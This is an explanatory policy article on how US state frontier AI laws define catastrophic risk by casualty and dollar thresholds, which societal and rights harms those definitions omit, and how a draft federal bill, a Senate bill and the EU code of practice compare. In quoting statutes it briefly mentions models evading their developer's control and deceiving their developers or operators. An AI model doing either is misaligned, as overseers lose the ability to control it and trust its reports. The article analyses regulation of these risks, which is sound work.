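# AI harms that casualty and dollar thresholds in frontier AI laws do not count

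## What frontier AI laws count as a catastrophe and what they leave out

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three US states have enacted one: California in September 2025, New York in March 2026 (as amended), and Illinois in July 2026. All three apply to a "frontier developer", a person or company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. What these larger developers must assess, publish and report depends mostly on the term "catastrophic risk", which the three states define by deaths, serious injuries and property damage. An AI system could help corrupt an election, or deprive millions of people of a legal right, without causing a catastrophe under that definition. Lawmakers, researchers and AI companies disagree about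 whether the law should count such harms, and how it could.

### One definition in three states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first. It grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of an earlier frontier AI bill, SB 1047. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group to develop a policy framework for frontier models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

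AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI legislation, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. One is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The other is more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". The harm must arise from "a single incident", and in that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

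- give "expert-level assistance" to someone who makes or releases a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user".

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, repeats California's definition almost word for word in its amended form (New York State Senate, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) dates the amended version to March 27, 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, has the same two thresholds, the same three kinds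 of conduct and the same exceptions. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

SB 53 also contains a second, slightly wider definition of catastrophic risk. Its whistleblower chapter replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model", so an employee's warning can concern a model below the computing threshold. The casualty and dollar thresholds and the list of conduct are the same in both definitions.

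The narrow scope seems deliberate, at least in California. In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature names the dangers it had in mind: AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

### What each condition removes

A harm has to meet every condition in the definition, so each condition works as a filter.

The casualty count includes only deaths and serious injuries. It leaves out the loss of liberty, privacy or a vote, so unlawful surveillance of a million people would not count toward the casualty or dollar thresholds unless it also led to injuries or property loss. None of the three acts defines "serious injury", so it is unclear whether the term includes severe psychological harm. A lawyer could argue that it does, because the acts use the narrower terms "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury" elsewhere.

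Property damage is the alternative way to meet the threshold, and it covers more than physical damage. All three acts define property as "tangible or intangible property", which in ordinary legal usage includes patents, trade secrets and money in an account as well as buildings. However, they do not count a fall in the value of equity, meaning ownership shares in a company, as damage or loss. This exclusion is in section 22757.16 of SB 53, section 1423 of the RAISE Act, and Section 25 of the Illinois text that the state Senate passed. Without it, a drop in share prices after an AI incident could push a fairly minor event past $1 billion.

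Even with intangible property included, this requirement excludes damage to things that have no owner or price, such as a court's credibility or public confidence in a vote count. Lost wages are a harder case, since people whom an AI system puts out of work lose money, but future earnings fit awkwardly under "damage to, or loss of, property".

The acts count only harm from "a single incident", which excludes harm that builds up gradually. If an unsupervised model broke into a payment network one night and took $20 from each of 60 million accounts, the $1.2 billion loss would count because it came from one theft. If a company used a model to set its prices and the model overcharged the same people by $20 each over two years, the total would be the same, but it would not count because it came from many small transactions. The overcharging would also fall outside the acts' list of covered conduct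 unless it amounted to unsupervised theft. The acts define "critical safety incident" but not "incident" alone, so it is unclear how long one incident can last, or whether a three-month disinformation campaign would be one incident or thousands.

The requirement of a material contribution excludes harms with many causes. If people come to distrust everything they read, frontier models may have contributed, but so may social media, partisan broadcasters and politicians. A developer could argue, perhaps correctly, that its model's share was too small to be material. The incident must also involve a frontier model, so a fake video from a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations falls outside the definition however much damage it does.

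The closed list of conduct probably excludes more harms than any other part of the definition. It does not include persuasion. A model that convinces ten million voters of a lie has not built a weapon, committed any of the named crimes or escaped its user's control. A less obvious gap is that the list's second item covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. On a plain reading, that item excludes a cyberattack that a criminal directs step by step while a frontier model does the technical work, even if the damage reaches $5 billion. An event under human direction can meet the definition only if the model helps with a weapon of the listed kinds or evades someone's control.

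Severity alone is therefore never enough to make a harm a catastrophic risk under any of the three acts. If officials used a frontier model to identify their opponents and plan their arrest, and hundreds of people died in the operation, the casualty count would be far above 50. The deaths would still not qualify, because humans supervised the model throughout, it assisted with no listed weapon, and it did exactly what its users wanted.

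### The exclusions

After the list of conduct, each act names three sources of risk that do not count even when everything else fits.

Information is exempt if anyone can already find it "in a substantially similar form" somewhere other than in a foundation model. This exemption mostly concerns weapons. For example, a model that repeats a chemistry textbook does not create a catastrophic risk by doing so. Harm from a frontier model combined with other software is also exempt if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This second exemption adds little because the main definition already requires a material contribution, but it does protect a developer whose model is one component of a larger system that fails.

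The remaining exclusion is for "lawful activity of the federal government". If a federal agency lawfully uses a frontier model for surveillance, policing or war, the resulting risk does not count as catastrophic under the statute, however many people it affects. The exclusion does not cover activity by state or foreign governments, or unlawful federal activity, although such activity would still have to meet the rest of the definition. The developer writes the risk assessment, so it is the first to judge what is lawful.

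Two other provisions give governments more latitude. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. New York and Illinois define a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body, so a government that trained its own frontier model would apparently not count as a frontier developer.

### What the definition triggers

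A large frontier developer's main duty is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which the acts define as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The framework must cover, among other things, the capability thresholds at which the company would consider a model dangerous, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) and the risks from using its own models internally. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report summarizing its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

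Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", some of which have a much lower threshold. One death or bodily injury is enough if it results from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with model weights. The other kinds of incident depend on the main definition of catastrophic risk. They are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

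| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Section protecting whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
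| Recurring official review | From 2027, of which models and developers the act covers | From 2028, of any part of the act | From 2029, of any part of the act |

In all three states, an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours, and the attorney general can sue for civil penalties when a large developer violates its duties.

Almost none of these requirements apply to a harm outside the definition. A developer can publish a complete and compliant framework that never mentions elections. The acts forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but not about the risk that a model will manipulate voters. A company must tell the state within days if a model gets out of control and breaks one person's arm, but it has nothing to report if a model under its user's control deceives a hundred million people. The whistleblower sections in California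 and Illinois are similarly limited. They protect certain safety staff who disclose a violation of the act or a serious danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An employee who discovers that a model is good at swaying elections would have to rely on other law for protection.

The transparency report must still state a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, so a company that bans election interference may well say so there. The acts also leave duties under other laws in force. The definition of "catastrophic risk" may change, though this is less likely in California than in the other two states. SB 53 requires a yearly review of the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not of "catastrophic risk". The New York and Illinois agencies may recommend updates to any part of their acts.

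### Four groups of missing harms

The harms that fall through these filters are varied, and they overlap. Four groups cover most of the debate.

Damage to democratic institutions means that elections, courts, legislatures or public consultations stop working properly. For example, forged evidence might mislead judges, or fake letters from constituents might drown out real ones. Such damage doesn't count toward the casualty threshold, and it doesn't count as property damage because the public as a whole bears the loss. If an unsupervised AI carried out a cyberattack that destroyed more than $1 billion of election equipment, the attack would count, but only the equipment would add to the total, not the harm to the election.

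Mass manipulation is the use of AI to distort what large numbers of people believe or do, through deception or pressure tailored to each person's weaknesses. It can be used to damage democratic institutions, commit fraud or increase a company's sales. The conduct list excludes it unless the manipulation amounts to one of the named crimes and the AI acts without human supervision.

Concentration of power means that a few people, companies or officials gain a growing share of political, economic or military control. Much of this can happen lawfully, through contracts, purchases and ordinary competition, and may involve no incident. An unlawful seizure of power might kill many people, but the legal definitions still leave it out if humans direct the models and no listed weapon is involved. The laws separately exclude lawful federal government activity, including activity that concentrates power.

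The last group includes violations of rights, such as privacy and equal treatment, and losses that are small for each person but affect very many people. The Legal Examiner, a legal news site, gives examples that the Illinois duty to report incidents does not cover. One lawsuit accuses the insurer Cigna of using an algorithm to deny tens of thousands of claims without individual review by doctors. Another alleges that Meta used AI to choose whom to lay off, and that the software disproportionately picked people with disabilities or people who had taken medical or family leave. These systems may not be frontier models, but the duty would not apply even if they were, because wrongly denied claims and discriminatory dismissals are not among the listed kinds of conduct.

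*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that all the US bills it compared define catastrophe by high casualty or economic thresholds, while the European Union's rules also cover rights violations, large-scale manipulation and environmental harm.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

None of the three state acts lets an agency stop the release of a model because it is dangerous. A draft federal bill from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, would create that power and tie it to the same casualty and dollar thresholds. Politico disclosed the draft on October 16, 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers* (2026), which cites Politico's report, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of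 causing more than $1 billion in damages.

The draft's thresholds match those in the state laws, but the rest of its test differs. The risk must be "imminent", a word the state definitions don't use. The draft also lists fewer causes: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model's evasion of its developer's controls. It omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as murder, assault, extortion and theft by a model acting without human supervision. Its coverage of cyberattacks may be wider than the state laws', since Reuters mentions no requirement that the attack lack human supervision. The draft still leaves out all four groups of harms missing from the state laws. The state laws therefore impose no duty to assess or report those harms, and the harms could never justify a blocking order under the draft.

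The draft grew out of a policy framework that Anthropic had published in June. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for government power to block or deter models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm, and warned in the same passage against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". Quartz (2026) lists the framework's four risks as biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. Like the draft, that list omits societal and rights harms.

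Much of the criticism concerned how hard the power would be to use. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that an order would do to the developer, to users and to the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim adds that the draft would displace state frontier AI laws such as SB 53, and that any stronger rule would need a new act of Congress because the department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model. Regulators therefore could not later add the harms that the draft leaves out.

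Other critics objected to using any numerical threshold. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports the charge that the draft lets technology firms dictate acceptable body counts and put a price on human life. This argument is weaker than Calvin's, because California had already written the same numbers into law a year earlier, and a threshold for government action does not permit harm below it.

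An Anthropic spokesperson defended the proposal, saying that it included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a longer response from Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that the draft translated the June framework into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices, and that it left out some of what Anthropic would eventually like to see in law. Mowshowitz replied that a company circulating a bill is showing what it would settle for. Cimino also conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said that Anthropic would revise it.

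## The case for keeping the definition narrow

Defenders of the narrow definition can argue, without calling the excluded harms trivial, that a law aimed at a handful of AI developers is a poor tool for addressing them. Five arguments support this view. Officials can count deaths and dollars without taking a political side. Developers can test for some dangers but not others. Other laws handle rights violations better, a vague definition would give officials too much power, and a broader bill would not pass.

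### How California narrowed its bill

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had a more open definition than the law that followed it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), which analyzed the bill's June 2024 text, a "critical harm" included weapons that cause mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, serious or violent felonies that a model commits autonomously, and a catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity". The bill set no number for "mass casualties", and it allowed damage from cyberattacks to be added up over "multiple related incidents".

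Lawmakers knew about the societal harms missing from the list. The committee's analysis opens with a letter from current and former OpenAI employees, who warned of entrenched inequality and "manipulation and misinformation" as well as loss of control.

The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In the part of the veto message that the committee's *SB 53* (2025) quotes, Newsom objected to a lack of evidence rather than to the range of harms. He agreed that "safety protocols must be adopted" but rejected a solution not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

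The working group that Newsom then convened, under Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) traces SB 53's basic approach to that report. (Cuéllar co-wrote *Trust but Verify* and has since joined Anthropic.) Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. The approach responds to a dilemma, because regulating early may lock in bad policy while waiting may leave the public exposed.

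The report also helped justify starting with a short list of dangers. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), it found growing evidence that models add to the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for concerns about loss of control. A legislature that follows the evidence would start with those risks. However, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and the assessments it requires can provide evidence only about the harms it defines. If no developer has to study manipulation, lawmakers may still know too little to regulate it in 2030.

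The committee called SB 53 "narrower than its predecessor". The version it analyzed in July 2025 had no catch-all and set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people. In other respects, that version was broader than the final law. It counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and covered models able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The bill Newsom signed lowered the casualty threshold to 50, but it dropped the words "scheme, or course of conduct" and counted a cyberattack only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. The July version could therefore have covered attacks under human direction, which the final law apparently does not cover.

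Sponsors who call their bills narrow often mean that few companies have to comply. When IBM and Meta complained about the RAISE Act, its sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores, answered that it would apply only to the very largest developers, according to the business news site PYMNTS. Representatives Scott Franklin and Jay Obernolte introduced a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. Franklin called it "a targeted approach" because it focuses on a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A law that covers very few companies can still cover many kinds of harm, so limiting the number of companies does not settle which harms to count.

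### Anthropic's four risks

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), the policy document behind its draft federal bill, would make developers test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could amplify the other three. Anthropic says it chose these risks because the harm could be severe and "difficult to reverse", and because frontier models might plausibly enable it soon. It also recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53.

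The framework leaves two ways to deal with the harms it omits. Anthropic expects that the list "may need to be adjusted over time". It also wants any federal law to displace state law only on the specific functions Congress takes over, such as catastrophic-risk testing. Its summary of the policy lists child safety and consumer protection as examples of what states could keep regulating. Anthropic's separate economic framework covers AI's effects on workers.

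Anthropic's criteria do not clearly exclude every societal harm. A lasting seizure of power, for example, would be severe and very hard to reverse. The criteria justify leaving out such a seizure only if frontier models are unlikely to enable one soon, which Anthropic does not argue in the framework.

### Counting without taking sides

A Republican attorney general and a Democratic one would count fifty deaths the same way, but they might disagree about what qualifies as "serious damage to democracy." If an AI-written campaign message reaches ten million people and the election is close, the losing party has every reason to call the message manipulation, and the winner to call it persuasion. An official applying such a test would have to side with one of them. SB 53 made the casualty threshold clearer than SB 1047 had by replacing "mass casualties" with a number.

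The count is easy only after a disaster, though, and the acts' main duties apply before one. A developer has to judge whether a risk of more than 50 deaths is "foreseeable and material", and two competent experts could disagree about that by a factor of a hundred. Attribution is also hard, because a casualty count doesn't show which model made a material contribution. Tech Policy Press' *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* criticizes an earlier Anthropic definition for treating individual models as the trigger of a catastrophe, when several models working together, or a model embedded in a larger system, might cause one.

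Experts who disagree about the chance of 50 deaths still agree on what a death is, while people who disagree about damage to democracy may not share a definition of it. A numeric threshold therefore removes an important kind of dispute, the one over definitions. But this is no reason to require that the harm come from a single incident, because an auditor can add up losses from a two-year fraud, not only losses from one night.

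### What a developer can test

Before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it breaks into a test network or gives correct instructions for growing a dangerous virus. Those skills don't depend on who the customer is, but the model's effect on an election depends on who uses it, who sees the output and how close the race is, none of which the developer controls. Companies already organize their testing around such skills. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for example, currently focuses on catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological threats, cybersecurity and loss of control.

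Persuasion risks differ less from weapons risks than they appear to, because most weapons risks also depend on a user. A model's instructions for growing a virus cause no deaths unless someone grows it. Testers measure the model's capability and separately estimate what people might do with it. They could do the same for persuasion by measuring how much a model changes people's minds. Anthropic seems to accept some version of this in Europe, where it says it has advocated for the EU Code of Practice. The code lists harmful manipulation among the risks to assess, though critics complain that it makes assessing many risks to rights optional.

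This argument justifies excluding manipulation only if persuasion tests cannot predict what happens outside the laboratory. The argument is stronger for excluding concentration of power, since it is hard to imagine a pre-release test that would reveal who will control an industry or a government in ten years. It does not justify excluding cyberattacks directed by people, because a developer tests for the same hacking skill whether or not a person gives the orders.

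### Leaving rights to other laws

Cigna, which was sued over denied claims, chose the software, decided how much review each claim would get and kept the records. Insurance regulators know what a proper review looks like. A company that trains a general-purpose model may know none of this, so a rule for insurers would probably work better than a rule for model developers.

*Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers should not have to do it alone. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the venture capital firm a16z, urges states to regulate "harmful in-state uses of AI, like fraud or discrimination". As an investor in AI companies,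 a16z has an interest in keeping duties off developers, though that does not make its proposal wrong. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion. It argues that a frontier statute should aim at large developers, because rules for particular models or uses may miss "the most distinctive and concerning risks posed by frontier AI development".

States are passing specialized laws quickly. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 14 states that enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar products this year, six under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control. A narrow federal law need not block such laws. Hashim notes that both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would displace state frontier AI laws but explicitly exempt child safety laws.

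This argument works much better for rights harms than for societal harms. A wrongly denied insurance claim has a victim, a defendant and a regulator, but a general loss of trust in recorded evidence has none of these. Nor can a discrimination statute stop someone from gaining power lawfully. Even for rights harms, the argument is weaker when the fault lies in the model itself, because thousands of employers, banks and landlords might inherit the same bias while each regulator saw only a few cases.

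Even for rights harms, the argument holds only if the other laws work and stay in force. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* reports that federal pressure led several states, including Colorado, Utah and Texas, to roll back or narrow AI legislation but did not stop the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

### Power over speech and business

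Under SB 1047, a governor who saw a fabricated image of a political ally probably could not have had the attorney general act against the AI model that produced it. Critics worried that the bill's catch-all for "other grave harms" would allow this, but the harm had to be comparable to mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only similar things. A company might still make its model refuse political satire to avoid a legal dispute. If the definition included "damage to democratic institutions", with no number attached, the governor's case would be stronger and the company's caution more understandable. The broader definition would also raise free-speech problems.

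Businesses also worry that rules will expand. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes emerging technologies, told Reason magazine that the California privacy agency's rules on automated decisions force companies to redesign products nationwide. Anthropic's framework calls for safeguards against "overbroad discretion", and one of its options would bar an agency from seeking remedies based on the agency's own risk assessment. Hashim describes the later draft bill as the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch". Hashim meant this as a criticism, but if the description is accurate, the fear of political misuse has some basis.

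Still, a broad definition does not have to be vague. A legislature could precisely name one societal harm, such as an AI system sending false voting dates to more than a million registered voters. The present definition also contains vague terms, such as "serious injury".

The danger of a wider definition also depends on what officials can do once a harm counts. The state acts mostly require disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point", arguing that detailed rules cannot keep up with AI. Adding a harm to what companies must report would give officials far less power than adding it to the grounds for blocking a model, although forced disclosure also raises constitutional questions. The argument about official power is therefore much stronger against widening Anthropic's draft bill than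 against widening SB 53.

### What can pass

Narrow bills seem to have fared better recently. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but SB 53 became law a year later, and New York and Illinois adopted nearly the same definition. In Congress, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act drew it from a larger proposal, the Great American AI Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

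But SB 1047 was also a bill about extreme harms, and it passed the state Senate 32–1 before the veto. The larger change in SB 53 was to the duties. It dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, the required shutdown capability and the new state board. Another Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper describes the same shift away from liability and toward transparency in several states. California's experience suggests that lighter duties help a bill pass, but it is weak evidence on whether SB 53 would have failed if it had also required companies to report on election manipulation.

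Narrow definitions have not ended opposition to these bills. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represent technology companies, opposed SB 53 in committee. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, included the RAISE Act in its "AI Terrible Ten". A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, criticizes some writers for accepting the need for targeted rules on catastrophic AI risk and then opposing the actual bills, including SB 1047 and the RAISE Act.

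The 14 chatbot laws show that legislators will vote for rules on smaller harms in separate bills. That supports keeping the first frontier bill short. It is a weaker reason to leave the definition alone once the bill is law, particularly in New York and Illinois, where officials may recommend changes to it.

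## The case for naming rights and societal harms in the definition

The officials who review the New York and Illinois acts could recommend adding the missing harms to the definition by name. Supporters argue that developers study the dangers the law requires them to study, so harms outside the definition go unmeasured. They also argue that a flaw in a widely used model spreads to every product built on it, and that sometimes only the company that trained the model can find the flaw. A bill in the US Senate and the European Union's AI Act, which comes with a code of practice on how to comply, both name such harms.

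### A Senate bill that names civil liberties

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, on September 29, 2025. It applies to developers of AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the three state laws. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, whose central term is "adverse AI incident". Such an incident can involve loss of control, a risk that an adversary will turn the system into a weapon, a threat to critical infrastructure, or a system that deceives its operators. It can also involve "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". An attempt to cause any of these also counts.

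The civil-liberties item has no casualty or dollar threshold. Unlike the state acts, the bill does not exclude lawful federal activity, so surveillance by a federal agency could qualify.

The definition of an adverse AI incident would determine what the Department of Energy tests for, without making anyone liable for such incidents. The department would run a program to "systematically collect data on the likelihood" of these incidents for each advanced system, and developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused, or that released a system without taking part, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no standard that a model must meet, so a developer that cooperated could release its model even if the tests went badly.

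The test results would inform a plan for permanent oversight, which the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress within 360 days of enactment. The plan would have to evaluate whether the tested systems could "undermine civil liberties" or threaten competition, while SB 53 requires no evidence about either risk.

However, the bill does not define "significant" or specify which liberties count, how much erosion is enough, or over what period. The word "incident" also suggests an event, while erosion is usually gradual, so a slow decline in competition might not qualify.

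The word "and" is also a problem because, read literally, it requires an incident to erode civil liberties, competition and labor markets all at once. A system for tracking political dissidents would not count unless it also hurt rival businesses and workers. A lawyer could defend that reading by pointing out that neighboring items in the list use "or". The sponsors probably meant each harm to count by itself, since the section on the oversight plan treats competition and civil liberties as separate subjects. Replacing "and" with "or" would remove the ambiguity.

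These flaws do limited damage in a bill about testing. The department could adopt a working definition of "significant" and revise it, and a poor choice would waste some tests without punishing a company. If Congress copied the phrase into a power to block models, like the one in Anthropic's draft, a judge would have to decide how much lost liberty justifies an order. The bill also offers no method for measuring a model's effect on civil liberties or the job market before anyone uses the model.

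At least one supporter valued the bill for other reasons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that AI could cause human extinction. Its post *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praises the bill's attention to loss of control, weapons, infrastructure and scheming but does not mention civil liberties.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and AGORA still listed it as a proposal in February 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

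### Europe's definition of systemic risk

The EU has gone further, because its AI Act is already law and includes rights and society in its central definition. Article 3(65), which the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes in full, defines "systemic risk" without a threshold for deaths or euros. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have "a significant impact on the Union market", because of either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the models.

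The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

The list of protected interests is very broad, but a systemic risk must also be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, and this condition could exclude many harms to those interests. Much of the argument over the code of practice was about the words "specific to". An employer, for example, can use a weaker model to discriminate against job applicants. If weaker models cause the same harm, a developer can argue that it is not specific to high-impact capabilities and is therefore not a systemic risk.

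### How rights became optional

The code is voluntary, but EU regulators presume that a developer that follows it complies with the Act, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025). The European Commission appointed independent experts to write the code, and close to 1,000 people and organizations from industry, universities and civil society took part.

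The first draft of the GPAI Code of Practice, from November 2024, treated harms to rights much like risks from weapons. Its systemic risks included large-scale discrimination and "persuasion and manipulation" alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*. The draft required signatories to base their risk assessments on that list, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*.

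The second draft, which followed in December, kept manipulation and illegal discrimination among five risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic. One of its examples of discrimination was a model that transfers "illegal discriminatory patterns to many downstream systems". Signatories also promised to consider a longer list of further risks, including surveillance, sexual images of children and harm to democratic processes, but they did not have to treat these as systemic.

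The third draft, dated March 11, 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025), cut the list of required risks to four: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) reproduces the list of risks that became optional, which covered discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes, the environment and financial stability. Large-scale manipulation of voters stayed on the required list, so not every danger to democracy became optional.

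The change also affected what developers and outside assessors had to do. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, points out that developers had to define an unacceptable level of risk only for the four required risks. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks that the developer had chosen to identify, so a company that left out privacy would face no outside check on that choice.

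### The drafters' reasons and their critics

One reason the drafters gave was that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms, were better suited to these risks. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, they also thought that companies building products on a model should answer for rights violations, because the model's developer cannot foresee every use. The drafters read Article 3(65) as covering only risks from the most advanced capabilities. And they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already had.

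On March 25, politicians who had negotiated the AI Act protested in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They included Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator, and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the member states. They argued that high-impact capabilities help determine which models fall under the strictest rules, and that developers of those models must assess all serious risks to rights and democracy, including those that arise simply because so many people use the models.

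The Act's text partly supports each side. Article 3(65) attaches the capability condition to the risk itself, which favors the drafters. But the Act's introductory recitals list bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as examples of systemic risk, and it would be odd for the definition to exclude them. The negotiators' account of their intent is useful evidence, though a court would start from the adopted text.

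Civil society groups criticized the other reasons. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter with groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19, examined the industry safety frameworks that the drafters had cited. Only one of the frameworks was intended to address human rights and child sexual abuse material meaningfully. Basing the code on them would therefore repeat the industry's omissions, which support the argument that companies mostly look for the harms they are required to look for.

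The groups also rejected the idea that rights harms are the responsibility of whoever builds the final product. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared general-purpose models to car engines, which regulators hold to safety standards without separately certifying every vehicle that uses them. The comparison works best for flaws in training data. As Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues note, researchers found child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image models, only because the dataset was open to outsiders. Most training data is not open, so the developer is often the only one who can find and remove such images. The comparison works less well for hiring, because the developer doesn't know the job or the applicants, as the employer does.

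CDT had an answer even to the drafters' reading of Article 3(65), citing research that found larger language models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against people who speak it. If bias can grow with capability, some discrimination would meet the drafters' own test. This is one finding about one kind of bias, but it is a reason not to assume that rights harms come only from weak or badly made models.

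### The final code's two tracks

The final code appeared on July 10, 2025, and Gilbert + Tobin describes it as an attempt to "split the difference". Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets up two tracks.

Signatories must always assess the same four risks as in the third draft. One of these, harmful manipulation, means enabling the strategic distortion of behavior or beliefs "by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". Signatories must define measurable levels of each risk based on what the model can do. To do this for manipulation, they must be able to measure how well a model can manipulate people before they release it.

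On the second track, the developer draws up its own list of risks its model could pose that might be systemic. The code gives examples, including non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes, economic security and concentration of power, which the second draft had not named. The developer then considers each risk's source and nature, including whether the damage would be hard to reverse, and decides which risks are systemic.

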